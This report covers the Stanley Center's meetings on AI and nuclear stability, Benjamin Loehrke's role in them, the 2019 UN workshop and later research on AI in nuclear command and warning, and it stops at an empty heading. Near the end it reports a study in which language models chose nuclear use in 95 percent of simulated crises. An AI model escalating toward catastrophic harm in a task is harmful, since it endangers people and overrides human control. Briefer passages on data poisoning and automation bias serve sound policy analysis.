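# Benjamin Loehrke and the Stanley Center's meetings on AI and nuclear stability

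## Who is Benjamin Loehrke, and what meetings did the Stanley Center hold?

Benjamin Loehrke is a nuclear policy specialist who has organized meetings on nuclear risk for the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a foundation in Muscatine, Iowa. In August 2019 the center helped bring experts from governments, technology firms and universities to United Nations headquarters in New York for two days of talks on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces were already looking for ways to use AI, and nuclear specialists wanted to know whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely. Loehrke has mainly hosted such meetings, and other people wrote most of the resulting publications.

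C. Maxwell and Elizabeth Stanley founded the center in 1956 as the Stanley Foundation. It began as a channel for charitable giving, moved into research and promoting international cooperation through the UN, and took its present name in 2019. It is a private operating foundation, meaning it spends its money mainly on its own programs rather than on grants. Those programs deal with climate change, nuclear weapons and mass violence.

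Benjamin Loehrke plans and runs all of the Stanley Center's work on nuclear weapons, according to the center's official biography, *Benjamin Loehrke* (2019). He came from the Ploughshares Fund, another international security foundation, where he designed advocacy strategy and coordinated networks of experts working for smaller nuclear arsenals. He has a master's in public policy from the University of Maryland and a bachelor's in political science from Indiana University. A later Stanley Center biography gives his title as senior program officer for nuclear weapons. Both biographies list arms control, nuclear strategy and defense budgeting among his areas of expertise, and neither mentions AI.

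### How the meetings work

The center picks a question, invites people who know different parts of it, often commissions papers, and publishes a summary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Insights from the Stanley Foundation's Policy Lab on Nuclear Security* describes one round from September 2016. The foundation paid for an outside assessment based on interviews, brought together a varied group of experts for two days, and issued a report on the risks and what advocates could do about them.

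The summaries rarely attribute an opinion to a named person. Participants in an October 2017 roundtable on social media and nuclear crises attended as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The resulting memo, the Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2019), contains the findings "as interpreted by the cochairs", and the participants neither reviewed nor approved it.

Nuclear experts have practical reasons for working like this. People with government jobs or contracts can think aloud without committing anyone to a position. Data is also scarce, since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, and the useful knowledge is spread across fields whose experts seldom work together. Movroydis interviewed the organizers for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford and one of Loehrke's cochairs,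 said in the interview that most writing on nuclear deterrence dates from the 1980s and assumes rational leaders. Psychologists were then just starting to produce the work that undermined this assumption. The drawback of the format is that readers cannot tell how widely participants shared a view. The most exact attributions in the 2017 memo are phrases like "Two roundtable participants argued."

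Track 2 dialogue is a related format with a narrower purpose: non-officials from different countries discuss matters that their governments may be unable to discuss directly, so the participants' nationalities are central. The 2017 roundtable had no national sides. Its 23 listed participants and organizers worked at institutions in the United States, Britain, Canada, Norway, Hungary and Israel, and none worked at an institution in Russia, China or North Korea. The 2019 workshop on AI was closer to Track 2 because the organizers commissioned papers from American, Chinese and Russian authors, but it also included experts from UN member states and from industry.

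### Stability, and the fear of losing one's weapons

Most of the argument about AI and nuclear weapons is about strategic stability. In the narrow sense, this means that neither of two nuclear powers has a serious opportunity or incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rising Nuclear Dangers* (2018) defines it more broadly, also requiring that neither side feel much pressure to build more weapons and that each can roughly predict what the other will do when tension is high.

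The narrow kind of stability depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, this was the accepted standard when the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their forces in 1969. If each side could still deliver an overwhelming blow after the worst attack the other could launch, no gain from attacking first would outweigh the damage from retaliation.

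Counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, works against this. Those systems are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. They consist of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and give or withhold nuclear orders. NC3 gets its most urgent information from early warning, the satellites, radars and analysis that detect an incoming attack.

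Suppose a country keeps forty nuclear missiles on trucks that move around forests. During a border war, its rival bombs several radar stations. The rival may only want to clear the way for its aircraft, but the radars also detect incoming missiles, and the country's leaders have heard that the rival's satellites and software can now find the trucks. If they wait, they may have nothing left to retaliate with. They come under pressure to fire while they still can, although the rival has not attacked any of their missiles.

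It hardly matters whether the software can find the trucks. The political scientist Jennifer Spindel argued, about AI in general, that the mere perception that it brings counterforce within reach is destabilizing. She wrote the introduction to the papers in *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' report of the New York workshop.

### The meetings, 2017 to 2022

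The Stanley Center has held meetings on technology and nuclear risk since at least July 2017. Its *Three Tweets to Midnight* page lists an event on cyber risks and nuclear command and control on July 18–19 of that year, but gives only the title. The social media roundtable followed in October, at the foundation's annual conference in Virginia. On September 7, 2018, the center and two Stanford institutions held a follow-up conference at the university. The workshop on military AI took place on August 13–14, 2019. In 2020 the Hoover Institution Press published the book that grew out of the two social media meetings, and on April 29 the center held an invitation-only online discussion of it. There is no known public readout of a Stanley Center meeting on AI between 2020 and 2022, although the same page lists an event on emerging technologies and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for September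 26–28, 2022.

### "Three Tweets to Midnight"

The social media project is the fullest example of Loehrke's work and contains most of his published words from these years. He told Movroydis that it began in a Stanford conference room in spring 2017, when President Trump was threatening the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un on Twitter and the organizers asked whether a tweet could start a nuclear war. The third organizer was Harold Trinkunas, a Stanford political scientist.

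By the end of the October roundtable, Loehrke, Lin, Trinkunas and their rapporteur, Danielle Jablanski, had turned to the question of how bad information shapes what a leader believes about an adversary in the days, weeks or years before a crisis. In their Stanley Foundation memo, they considered this slower effect far more likely than a leader suddenly deciding to use a nuclear weapon, which they still thought possible. Stress then makes those beliefs harder to change, because people under stress take in less information, consider fewer options and resist evidence against what they already think. In some scenarios a leader would have four minutes or less to decide, leaving little time to consider anything beyond what they already believed.

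The evidence for this was thin, as the memo acknowledges. In May 2017 hackers reportedly planted inflammatory remarks attributed to Qatar's ruler on the country's news agency, and neighboring states cut diplomatic ties even though Qatar denied the remarks. In December 2016 Pakistan's defense minister, apparently believing a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. Neither episode came close to a nuclear crisis. The cochairs described such cases as few and low in intensity, and said it was unclear under what conditions, if any, the influence on leaders would be significant.

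The cochairs also saw effects in the other direction, and suggested that some leaders may become more cautious when governments find it harder to keep military preparations secret. One participant had used live social media reports to work out the approximate range of a North Korean missile while it was still in the air. Amateur investigators had exposed false accounts of the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine.

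Conn (2017), in *Three Tweets to Midnight*, reposted an earlier version for the Future of Life Institute on November 15, 2017. Its opening question was how social media might "challenge decision making" in a nuclear crisis. In the revised text, the wording is a little stronger: "threaten rational decision making".

The book, which has ten chapters by fourteen contributors, goes further than the memo. Its central claim is that the sheer volume of easily produced, unverified information increasingly puts crisis stability at risk, because it pushes leaders and publics toward fast, intuitive judgment when they most need to think slowly. In the opening chapter, *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) argue this by imagining the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 in the age of Twitter. President Kennedy had days to deliberate before he announced that Soviet missiles were in Cuba.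 With commercial satellite pictures, private analysts might have published the news first, and unhappy Pentagon officials might have leaked the invasion plan he had rejected.

It is a good story, but it depends on public pressure pushing toward war. As evidence, the chapter cites a study about China for the finding that publics strongly disapprove of inaction after a provocation.

*Gaming Communication on the Global Stage* (Kumleben and Woolley, 2020) has the most concrete evidence that someone can use social media to deceive a particular politician. During the 2017 British election, Labour campaign staff disagreed with the strategy of their leader, Jeremy Corbyn. They spent about £5,000 on advertisements targeted narrowly at Corbyn and his close aides, so that they would think the staff were following instructions. Kumleben and Woolley reason that a foreign government could easily do the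 same. That may be true, but the staff knew their target unusually well, and the advertisements misled Corbyn about his own campaign without changing his mind about policy.

Ben O'Loughlin, a professor of politics in London and one of the contributors, doubted the premise. He argued that people understand events through long-held stories about how the world works, and that there is too little evidence that social media persuade people better than older media do. Loehrke and his coeditors reported this objection in their closing chapter and put the relation between social media and hasty thinking at the top of their list for further research.

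The book's recommendations come from its closing chapter, *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information*, by Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke (2020). Russian missiles would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and American land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, so a president might feel bound to launch them on warning of an attack, before they are destroyed. The three editors suggested dropping the requirement to be able to launch on warning, scrapping the silo missiles, or making them mobile. They wanted more than one person to have to agree to a nuclear strike. They also proposed teams of specialists to help leaders judge information from outside official channels, including social media. All but the last of these measures would give leaders more time or add a check whatever the source of the pressure, so the case for them holds even if O'Loughlin is right.

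AI plays a small part in this work. The memo does not use the term, though it mentions the algorithms that sort audiences for advertisers and the automated accounts, or bots, that spread messages. The Hoover Institution, announcing the book, called bots "automated artificial intelligence systems", which overstates what most of the bots in the book can do. Kumleben and Woolley describe programs that like and repost content, flood a topic with noise or lie dormant until someone needs them. They cite estimates that bots make up as much as 15 percent of Twitter's 335 million users. They also say that propagandists use advances in AI to amplify some ideas and suppress others. Jablanski and colleagues warn about deepfakes, or fabricated video and audio. In all these cases, AI changes what a leader or the public hears without changing the weapons or warning systems.

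The online discussion in April 2020 covered the same subject. Rose McDermott of Brown University spoke on the psychology of "post-truth" political beliefs, and Kristin Ven Bruusgaard of the University of Oslo spoke on crisis stability. Loehrke was the contact for the event.

### What Loehrke has put his name to on AI

Two short statements on AI from this period carry Loehrke's name, and he shares both with other people.

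One is the foreword to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs report on the 2019 workshop. He signed it with Chris King of the UN disarmament office and Brian Finlay, president of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. They wrote that AI could improve health and well-being, but that some uses could undermine peace and security by raising safety concerns, speeding up conflicts or loosening human control over how wars are fought. They stressed that technology firms belonged in the discussion, and hoped the project would be a starting point for fuller talks among governments, industry and researchers. The foreword does not mention nuclear weapons. Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center, not Loehrke, wrote the summary of what participants said.

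The other is a much more specific passage in the closing chapter of the 2020 book. Trinkunas and colleagues wrote that AI and machine learning, combined with sensors that are now everywhere, have a growing potential to reveal the location of missile submarines and mobile launchers. A second strike depends on these weapons, which survive by being hard to find. The editors added that if states with small arsenals come to fear that cyberweapons or other new technology could disarm them, they may lean toward using nuclear weapons first or toward "fail-deadly" doctrines, under which retaliation goes ahead even if an attack cuts off the leadership. They did not estimate how close any country was to finding a submarine this way.

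## What did the 2019 United Nations workshop conclude?

The participants concluded that the effects of military AI on international peace and security were largely unclear. They described some ways it could help and several ways it could go wrong, mostly through people trusting systems they cannot check or acting too quickly. The published summary contains almost nothing on nuclear weapons. The only belief it attributes to every participant is that discussion of military AI, apart from autonomous weapons, had barely begun.

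### Two days in New York

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Stimson Center and the Stanley Center convened the meeting, titled "The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence". In his 2018 disarmament agenda, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged member states to understand new military technologies better and governments to talk more with companies and civil society. Companies' involvement mattered because private firms and universities develop most AI, largely for civilian purposes.

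Swiss government funding made the project possible. In their foreword, the organizers also thank two Swiss foreign ministry officials, Reto Wollenmann and Beatrice Müller, for guiding the project throughout. The American and Chinese discussion papers are dated July 2019, a month before the workshop. Jennifer Spindel's introduction came later, since it cites articles from September 2019. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published the whole collection on June 3, 2020.

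The participants were experts from member states, industry, academia and research institutions, including people from multinational companies and international nongovernmental organizations. The report does not name them or the states and companies they came from. The Stanley Center had published a participant list for its 2017 roundtable on social media. Perry World House (2025), a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, attached a full list of participants to its report on a nuclear policy conference held in September 2023. Publishing names does little to discourage candor because it does not reveal who said what, although some officials may not want it known that they attended.

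### How an error could go unseen

Melanie Sisson's three-page summary of the discussion is also available separately, as the Stimson Center's *Multistakeholder Perspectives on the Potential Benefits, Risks, and Governance Options*. She grouped the discussion under risks, benefits and governance. Participants distinguished software that helps a person decide from machines that act on their own. Much of Sisson's account of the risks is about software that advises people, although lethal autonomous weapons get most of the public attention because they are easy to imagine.

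Suppose a commander receives an assessment from a system that combines thousands of radar tracks, intercepted messages and photographs, and nobody on the staff can follow how the system reached it. If the designers prioritized transparency, the staff may still be able to tell whether the system is working as intended. Otherwise, they may miss an error, whether it is accidental or caused by an enemy who hacked the system or slipped false examples into its training data, a technique known as data poisoning.

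Complexity can also make people less likely to catch a system's mistakes, because those who cannot understand the system may simply trust it.

Time pressure makes this worse. A commander who wants to decide faster than an adversary, or fears the adversary will decide faster, may act at once on whatever the software presents. Some participants worried that this would increase automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. Combat could eventually move faster than anyone can understand. People would then lose some control over the fighting, which Sisson warned could become more destructive.

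### The evidence on automation bias

Sisson called these biases "known" but cited no research on them. Scharre (2019) gave some evidence in his workshop paper, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2003, the American Patriot air defense system twice fired on friendly forces, and the people supervising it failed to stop it.

Later research suggests that the bias is real but varies a good deal between users. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer.

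On the easier pictures, people could check the AI's advice by looking. When the AI was wrong on these, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. An error rate of 8 percent would be terrible in a missile warning center, but a classroom exercise can't establish what the rate would be there.

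Kahn and colleagues also found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of the rounds counted, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include people whose first answer was right, who heard the AI agree and who had nothing to change. The researchers describe counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total of 1,592 looks too large for that. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, the study should have produced about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind.

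The same problem would make the figures for following wrong advice too low, because people who had already made the AI's mistake could not switch to it. The cadets' advantage over the public should hold despite this, because they did much better in the practice rounds and so probably had more right answers that they could change to wrong ones.

Two other results bear on the concern about trust raised at the workshop. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference, and none that was statistically significant in either group, so some apparent deference to machines may be ordinary deference to advice. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but they had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the description did not indicate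 whether it was right. Relying on a claim about testing is sensible if the claim is true, but soldiers will rarely be able to check.

The experiment cannot show whether time pressure worsens the bias, because everyone in it worked under time pressure. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that earlier reviews did identify time pressure and mental overload as causes, which supports the workshop participants' concern. Their own review of 35 studies found less support for transparency as a remedy. Explanations of an AI system's output can make people more willing to accept it, but often fail to improve their decisions. Very technical explanations and very simple ones can both strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Getting users to check the answer seems to work better, but it takes time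 that a commander in a hurry does not have.

Experience with a task probably reduces automation bias. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many of the experiments that found the bias used paid online volunteers with no stake in the result, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. This fits the workshop's call for better training of military personnel and officials, although Kahn and colleagues did not test whether training was why the cadets did better.

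### Arms racing and alarmism

Participants worried more about competition between states than about lone individuals, who they thought could not apply AI on a large scale. Sisson listed three harms from this competition. Governments in past arms races wasted a great deal of money. Each country also tends to see its rivals' new capabilities as a threat, which makes all of them less secure. And because armed forces and companies were still finding out what AI was good for, competition could push them to field systems before testing them enough and to hide what they were doing.

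The last harm adds to the danger of hidden errors. A hurried program is more likely to produce a faulty system, and secrecy means fewer outsiders can notice the fault.

Sisson wrote that the risks were "not small", but that it was important not to be alarmist about them. She did not explain the warning, though her account of arms racing suggests a reason for it. Uncertainty about how armed forces will use AI creates fear, which helps drive states to race. A government that hears exaggerated claims about a rival's AI may rush to deploy its own. The summary does not estimate how likely any of the risks is, so readers cannot use it to judge whether a particular fear is exaggerated.

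### The benefits

The benefits of AI get about as much space as arms racing and speed combined. Participants thought AI had already brought remarkable improvements in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. It could collect and analyze more images and data with greater accuracy, including from places people cannot reach. Commanders could use the results for tasks from scheduling equipment maintenance to reducing harm to civilians.

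The other benefits were still mostly possibilities. AI could take over dull, dirty or dangerous jobs and keep people out of harm's way. It could cut the cost of logistics and sensing. It might also help peacekeeping by giving a clearer picture of what armed groups and forces can do and what they want, but Sisson did not describe how this would work or give an example.

Better surveillance could help an army avoid hitting a school, but it could also help a nuclear power find its rival's mobile missiles. Loehrke and his coeditors raised this second possibility as a risk in their 2020 book. Sisson's summary lists better surveillance only as a benefit.

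Participants valued AI for giving decision makers more and better information, but they also feared that decision makers would act on it too quickly. The same system could have both effects, depending on how much time its users have. A planning staff with a week to choose a supply route can question what the software tells them, but a ship's crew with two minutes to identify an aircraft mostly cannot.

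### How much agreement there was

Sisson indicated roughly how widely participants agreed, but she recorded no votes, named no speakers and reported no country's position. Participants "debated" some questions, and on others "some, though not all" were skeptical. She reported "broad agreement" that governments and companies would have to work together to get the benefits, and "general agreement" on several points about governance. The only belief she attributed to "all participants" was that discussion of military AI was underdeveloped.

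General agreement means little unless the reader knows who attended. Thirty people who work on arms control and corporate ethics might agree on something that a general or a weapons manufacturer would reject. The phrase "experts from member states" could refer to diplomats, officers or scientists, and it doesn't indicate whether any of them spoke for a government. The summary is therefore not evidence that the United States, China or Russia accepted anything in it.

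It is also hard to separate the group's views from Sisson's. For instance, she attributed the concern about misplaced trust to the participants but wrote the passage on opaque systems in her own voice. Like the 2017 memo, earlier Stanley Foundation reports by Kelsey Hartigan (2011) and Elizabeth Turpen included a notice that participants had not approved the text. Sisson's summary has no such notice, but nothing in it suggests they approved it.

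The summary is still useful as a record of what worried a mixed group of specialists in 2019. Sisson called their discussion candid. Deciding whether their worries were justified requires other evidence, as it does with automation bias.

### Nuclear weapons

The word "nuclear" appears once in the summary, where participants debated whether AI could be used effectively to hack, distort or corrupt command-and-control systems, including early warning systems for nuclear weapons. Sisson did not report any conclusion from this debate.

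She did record a related point, that armed forces will probably connect several AI systems to one another, which could make a malfunction in command and control harder to identify. For example, one program might label satellite images, another combine the labels with radar data, and a third rank the threats. If the first mislabels a fuel truck as a missile launcher, the officer who receives the ranking sees only a high threat. Checking the other two programs would reveal no fault, because they worked correctly.

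The summary does not cover whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces, whether the fear of losing those forces might lead a country to fire first, or whether a machine should ever have authority to launch. The broader worries about opaque software and haste apply strongly to nuclear warning, where leaders may have only minutes, but Sisson did not report that anyone at the workshop made that connection. Most of the nuclear argument in the UN report comes from Spindel's introduction and the commissioned papers, whose authors expressed their own views rather than the group's.

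## How did the American, Chinese and Russian papers think AI could affect nuclear deterrence?

Paul Scharre, the American author, and Vadim Kozyulin, the Russian, both expected AI to make deterrence less stable. Scharre worried about accidents, haste and leaders who give machines authority in advance. Kozyulin worried that AI would expose the submarines and command posts a country needs to retaliate. The Chinese paper contains almost nothing about nuclear weapons, though its argument about the speed of war is relevant to them. None of the authors was writing for a government. Jennifer Spindel's introduction makes the papers sound more alike than they are.

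### Scharre: accidents, haste and orders given in advance

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine. He expected it to change war through many uses, most of them no more worrying than the military use of computers, but he considered nuclear operations an exception.

One of his main concerns was the lack of realistic training data. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day. Armed forces cannot gather comparable data, because wars are rare and no exercise fully reproduces one. Military software might therefore do well in training but fail in combat because conditions were slightly different.

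The shortage is worst for a surprise nuclear attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union ran Operation RYaN, which tracked possible signs that the United States was about to strike, such as how much blood was in blood banks and what national leaders were doing. Nobody could know which signs mattered, because nobody had ever seen such an attack. A modern prediction program would also have no past attacks to learn from, and its users might not notice this if they couldn't see how it reached its predictions.

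Scharre's second concern was predelegation, which means authorizing a subordinate or a machine in advance to act without a new decision by leaders. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders decided to attack if Soviet forces shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When Soviet forces did shoot one down, the leaders changed their minds. A machine with the original instruction would have attacked. Such an unwanted attack can happen even if the software works perfectly, because people are bad at predicting what they will want in a crisis.

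An article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, explains that the same rigidity can make a threat more credible, because a leader who has handed the launch decision to a computer can no longer back down. Predelegation might therefore strengthen deterrence, but a false alarm could trigger a launch that the leader can't stop.

In 1983, the Soviet warning satellites, called Oko, mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was malfunctioning because, according to Spindel, five missiles seemed too few to start a nuclear war. Scharre feared that automation bias would keep a future officer from doing the same. Petrov was also lucky, since a false alarm showing 200 missiles would have seemed real by the same reasoning.

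Scharre and Spindel disagree about the Patriot accidents of 2003, which killed three people aboard a British and an American plane. Spindel wrote that the Patriot was in an automated mode that lets it fire without human action, and used the case to warn against giving machines nuclear launch authority. Scharre wrote that humans were in the loop, and used the case to show that keeping them there does not guarantee safety. The difference matters for policy because requiring a human decision might have saved the crews if the machine fired by itself, but not if its operators believed a wrong identification. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is closer to Scharre and blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

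Scharre based his warning about speed on the stock market. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down nearly 10 percent in minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. No regulator can pause a war, so countries would have to build their own circuit breakers. But a country that paused alone might lose the battle, which gives it a reason not to build them. Like the workshop participants, Scharre also worried that competing countries would cut corners on testing.

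### Kozyulin: hidden forces and the replies of a weaker power

Kozyulin, of the Russian Center for Policy Research, began with the narrow definition of strategic stability that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted in June 1990. He noted that it left out every other country's arsenal, and argued that military AI could undermine stability under any definition.

His main examples are ways AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Fleets of uncrewed vessels could find and follow submarines, and he saw the US Navy's Sea Hunter as a prototype. Better targeting could let a country destroy command and communications sites with small nuclear bombs or even conventional weapons, instead of the large warheads it once needed. AI could also link space sensors to missile defenses, making it easier to intercept missiles that survived a first strike.

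Kozyulin also thought that machines could take over assessing threats without anyone deciding that they should. A military operations center in Moscow already had software that monitored open sources, forecast world events and drafted recommendations. As information piled up and time ran short, there would be more temptation to let the software choose the response too. He called this possible handover "a purely technical unwitting one". The Russian military was still reluctant. Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences, thought AI should only prepare information for commanders.

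A rule that only humans may order a launch would not prevent this, because a president could give the order personally and still depend entirely on information from a machine about what was happening.

Finally, Kozyulin expected countries that could not keep up to look for "asymmetric" replies, meaning different and often more destructive weapons. President Putin had contrasted Russia's defense budget of about $48 billion with more than $700 billion in the United States. Kozyulin cited Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone that he said could deliver a warhead of up to 100 megatons against a coastal city.

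He did not claim that AI had provoked Poseidon, so the example shows only how Russia has answered other American advances. Horowitz noted controversy over whether the weapon exists and how close it is to deployment.

### The Chinese paper: flash wars and forecasts

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a nongovernmental organization in Beijing, mentions nuclear weapons in its paper only in comparisons, such as when it remarks that law tends to lag behind new military technology. The association published the paper under its own name, though Spindel refers to the author as Wu Jinhuai.

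The association expected AI's speed to transform combat. It cited a simulated air battle in 2016 in which a program called Alpha, flying an F-15, beat a human pilot in a more modern F-22 by reacting 250 times faster. It wrote that hypersonic missiles and massed attacks by intelligent weapons could bring "flash wars", in which leaving the fighting to machines "might be the only way out". But it also wrote that human soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers, and that the biggest challenge is ensuring they can take over at any time. It did not explain how people could judge when to step in if combat moved too fast for them to fight.

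The paper also suggests that AI could predict the outcome of a war more accurately and test war plans in simulated games. Spindel saw some hope in this, because countries might fight less often if they only started wars they expected to win. But she thought better predictions were dangerous when nuclear weapons were involved, because there uncertainty is "a feature, not a bug". A country that doubts it can find every enemy missile has a good reason not to attack. A program that put the chance of success at 97 percent could remove that doubt, even if the figure was wrong.

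### Spindel's three nuclear risks

Spindel identified three main risks to deterrence. First, AI could make counterforce attacks possible, or seem to. Second, it could lead a state to use its nuclear weapons deliberately because it fears losing them. Governments want these weapons always to fire when ordered and never otherwise. If an enemy might sink a state's submarines or hack their systems, its leaders can no longer be sure the weapons will fire when ordered, and using them now may look better than waiting. Third, accidents could happen as states use AI at ever higher levels of nuclear decision making.

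These risks can make one another worse. In Spindel's example, a country that fears an AI-assisted attack on its nuclear forces raises its alert level and authorizes commanders in advance to launch. This protects its ability to retaliate but makes an accidental launch more likely. The rival that developed the targeting software could end up in more danger than before.

Belief in a capability can be enough to cause this because the belief is hard to disprove. A submarine crew that has noticed no drone behind it cannot tell whether it is alone or the drone is very quiet. The rival cannot easily offer reassurance either, because it would have to reveal what its sensors and software can find, which would help the submarines hide, and it would make the same promises if it were lying. Leaders therefore have to guess, and many will assume the worst. The rival may also overestimate its own technology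 and attempt a strike it would otherwise have thought hopeless.

### Did all three authors see promise in early warning?

The papers in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs collection do not support Spindel's statement that the authors agreed AI showed promise for nuclear early warning. The Chinese paper never mentions early warning. Kozyulin mentions it twice, both times in discussing air or missile defense. In one case he reports that these defenses become twice as efficient when combined with "early warning systems", but the article he cites is about electronic warfare battalions, so the phrase looks like a mistranslation. In the other, he predicts that better air defense and early warning, built in response to drones, would lead both sides to militarize further.

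Scharre wrote that accurate AI warning of a surprise attack "could be stabilizing" because nobody would attempt an attack that was certain to be detected. But he cautioned that there is too little data to know which signs indicate such an attack.

AI may still be useful in early warning. Spindel argued that a nuclear missile could arrive in as little as eight minutes, so faster processing would give leaders more time to think. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) also thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, provided people understand the risks better. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information.

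Scharre's objection about data is very strong against predicting an attack from signs like blood supplies. It is weaker against recognizing a missile in flight, because decades of missile tests provide real examples, although Spindel thought a reliable system would need far more.

When an event is very rare, even a good detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a warning system catches 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. Over a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would catch 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1 percent of its alarms would be real.

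Catching every attack would barely change this figure, because nearly all alarms come from quiet days. Reducing false alarms to one in a million quiet days would raise it to about 50 percent. Requiring a second, equally good sensor to agree would have about the same effect, if the two made their mistakes independently. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from a satellite but not from a radar, but two AI programs trained on the same simulated attacks might share their errors.

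How far officers can trust an alarm also depends on how likely an attack is. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 a day, about half of the original system's alarms would be real, so officers could not dismiss an alarm or safely act on it.

### What research in 2025 and 2026 adds

Later work pays more attention to AI outside the nuclear forces. In a June 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that conventional military AI can contribute to nuclear escalation because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. For example, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. If AI helped an enemy disable such a satellite during a conventional war, the United States might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Software that advises commanders could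 also mislead them about an adversary's intentions. The SIPRI researchers think AI may be good at predicting where a missile will land, which depends on physics, and much worse at inferring what a government intends.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, suggest that this indirect route is the more immediate one in the United States. They report that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority, though work continues on uses such as NC3 cybersecurity. It is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

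Two other publications describe dangers close to those Kozyulin feared. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) warns that leaders making nuclear decisions may not know that AI shaped the information in front of them. Slovic and Lin's *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) argues that current systems could contribute to a war by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Lin made a similar argument about social media in his work with Loehrke.

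Researchers disagree more about counterforce. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher at once across a large country, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Finding submarines would take a huge number of sensors, and the batteries and underwater communications they need are limited. The SIPRI researchers likewise expect large, varied arsenals to remain relatively secure, but think smaller forces like those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. Pimpale (2026) is more worried and argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another.

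The disagreement is partly about how fast technology will improve. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He shows how uncertain the pace is by citing a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for machines to do mathematical research. Machines were doing it within ten years. That weakens any reassurance based on slow progress in software, although better software alone does not make an underwater drone's battery last longer.

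Horowitz's main prediction is that countries confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate because they have more reason to fear losing their weapons. If he is right, the two main worries of 2019 are connected, because surveillance that threatens a small arsenal also gives its owner a reason to accept less reliable machines.

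There is still little evidence of how AI affects nuclear deterrence. Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that there was no empirical basis for saying whether AI would make deterrence more or less stable. Biddle's later article, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), is about a confrontation that would be an important case if its headline is right. The SIPRI researchers report that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and a strategic early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but its 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify their use.

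Simulations are a poor substitute for real cases. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. According to a critique in War on the Rocks, games played entirely by language models show how the models behave but very little about a conflict under human control. The result is a good reason not to let these models make launch decisions, though few people were proposing to do so.

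### Which claims about AI are out of date

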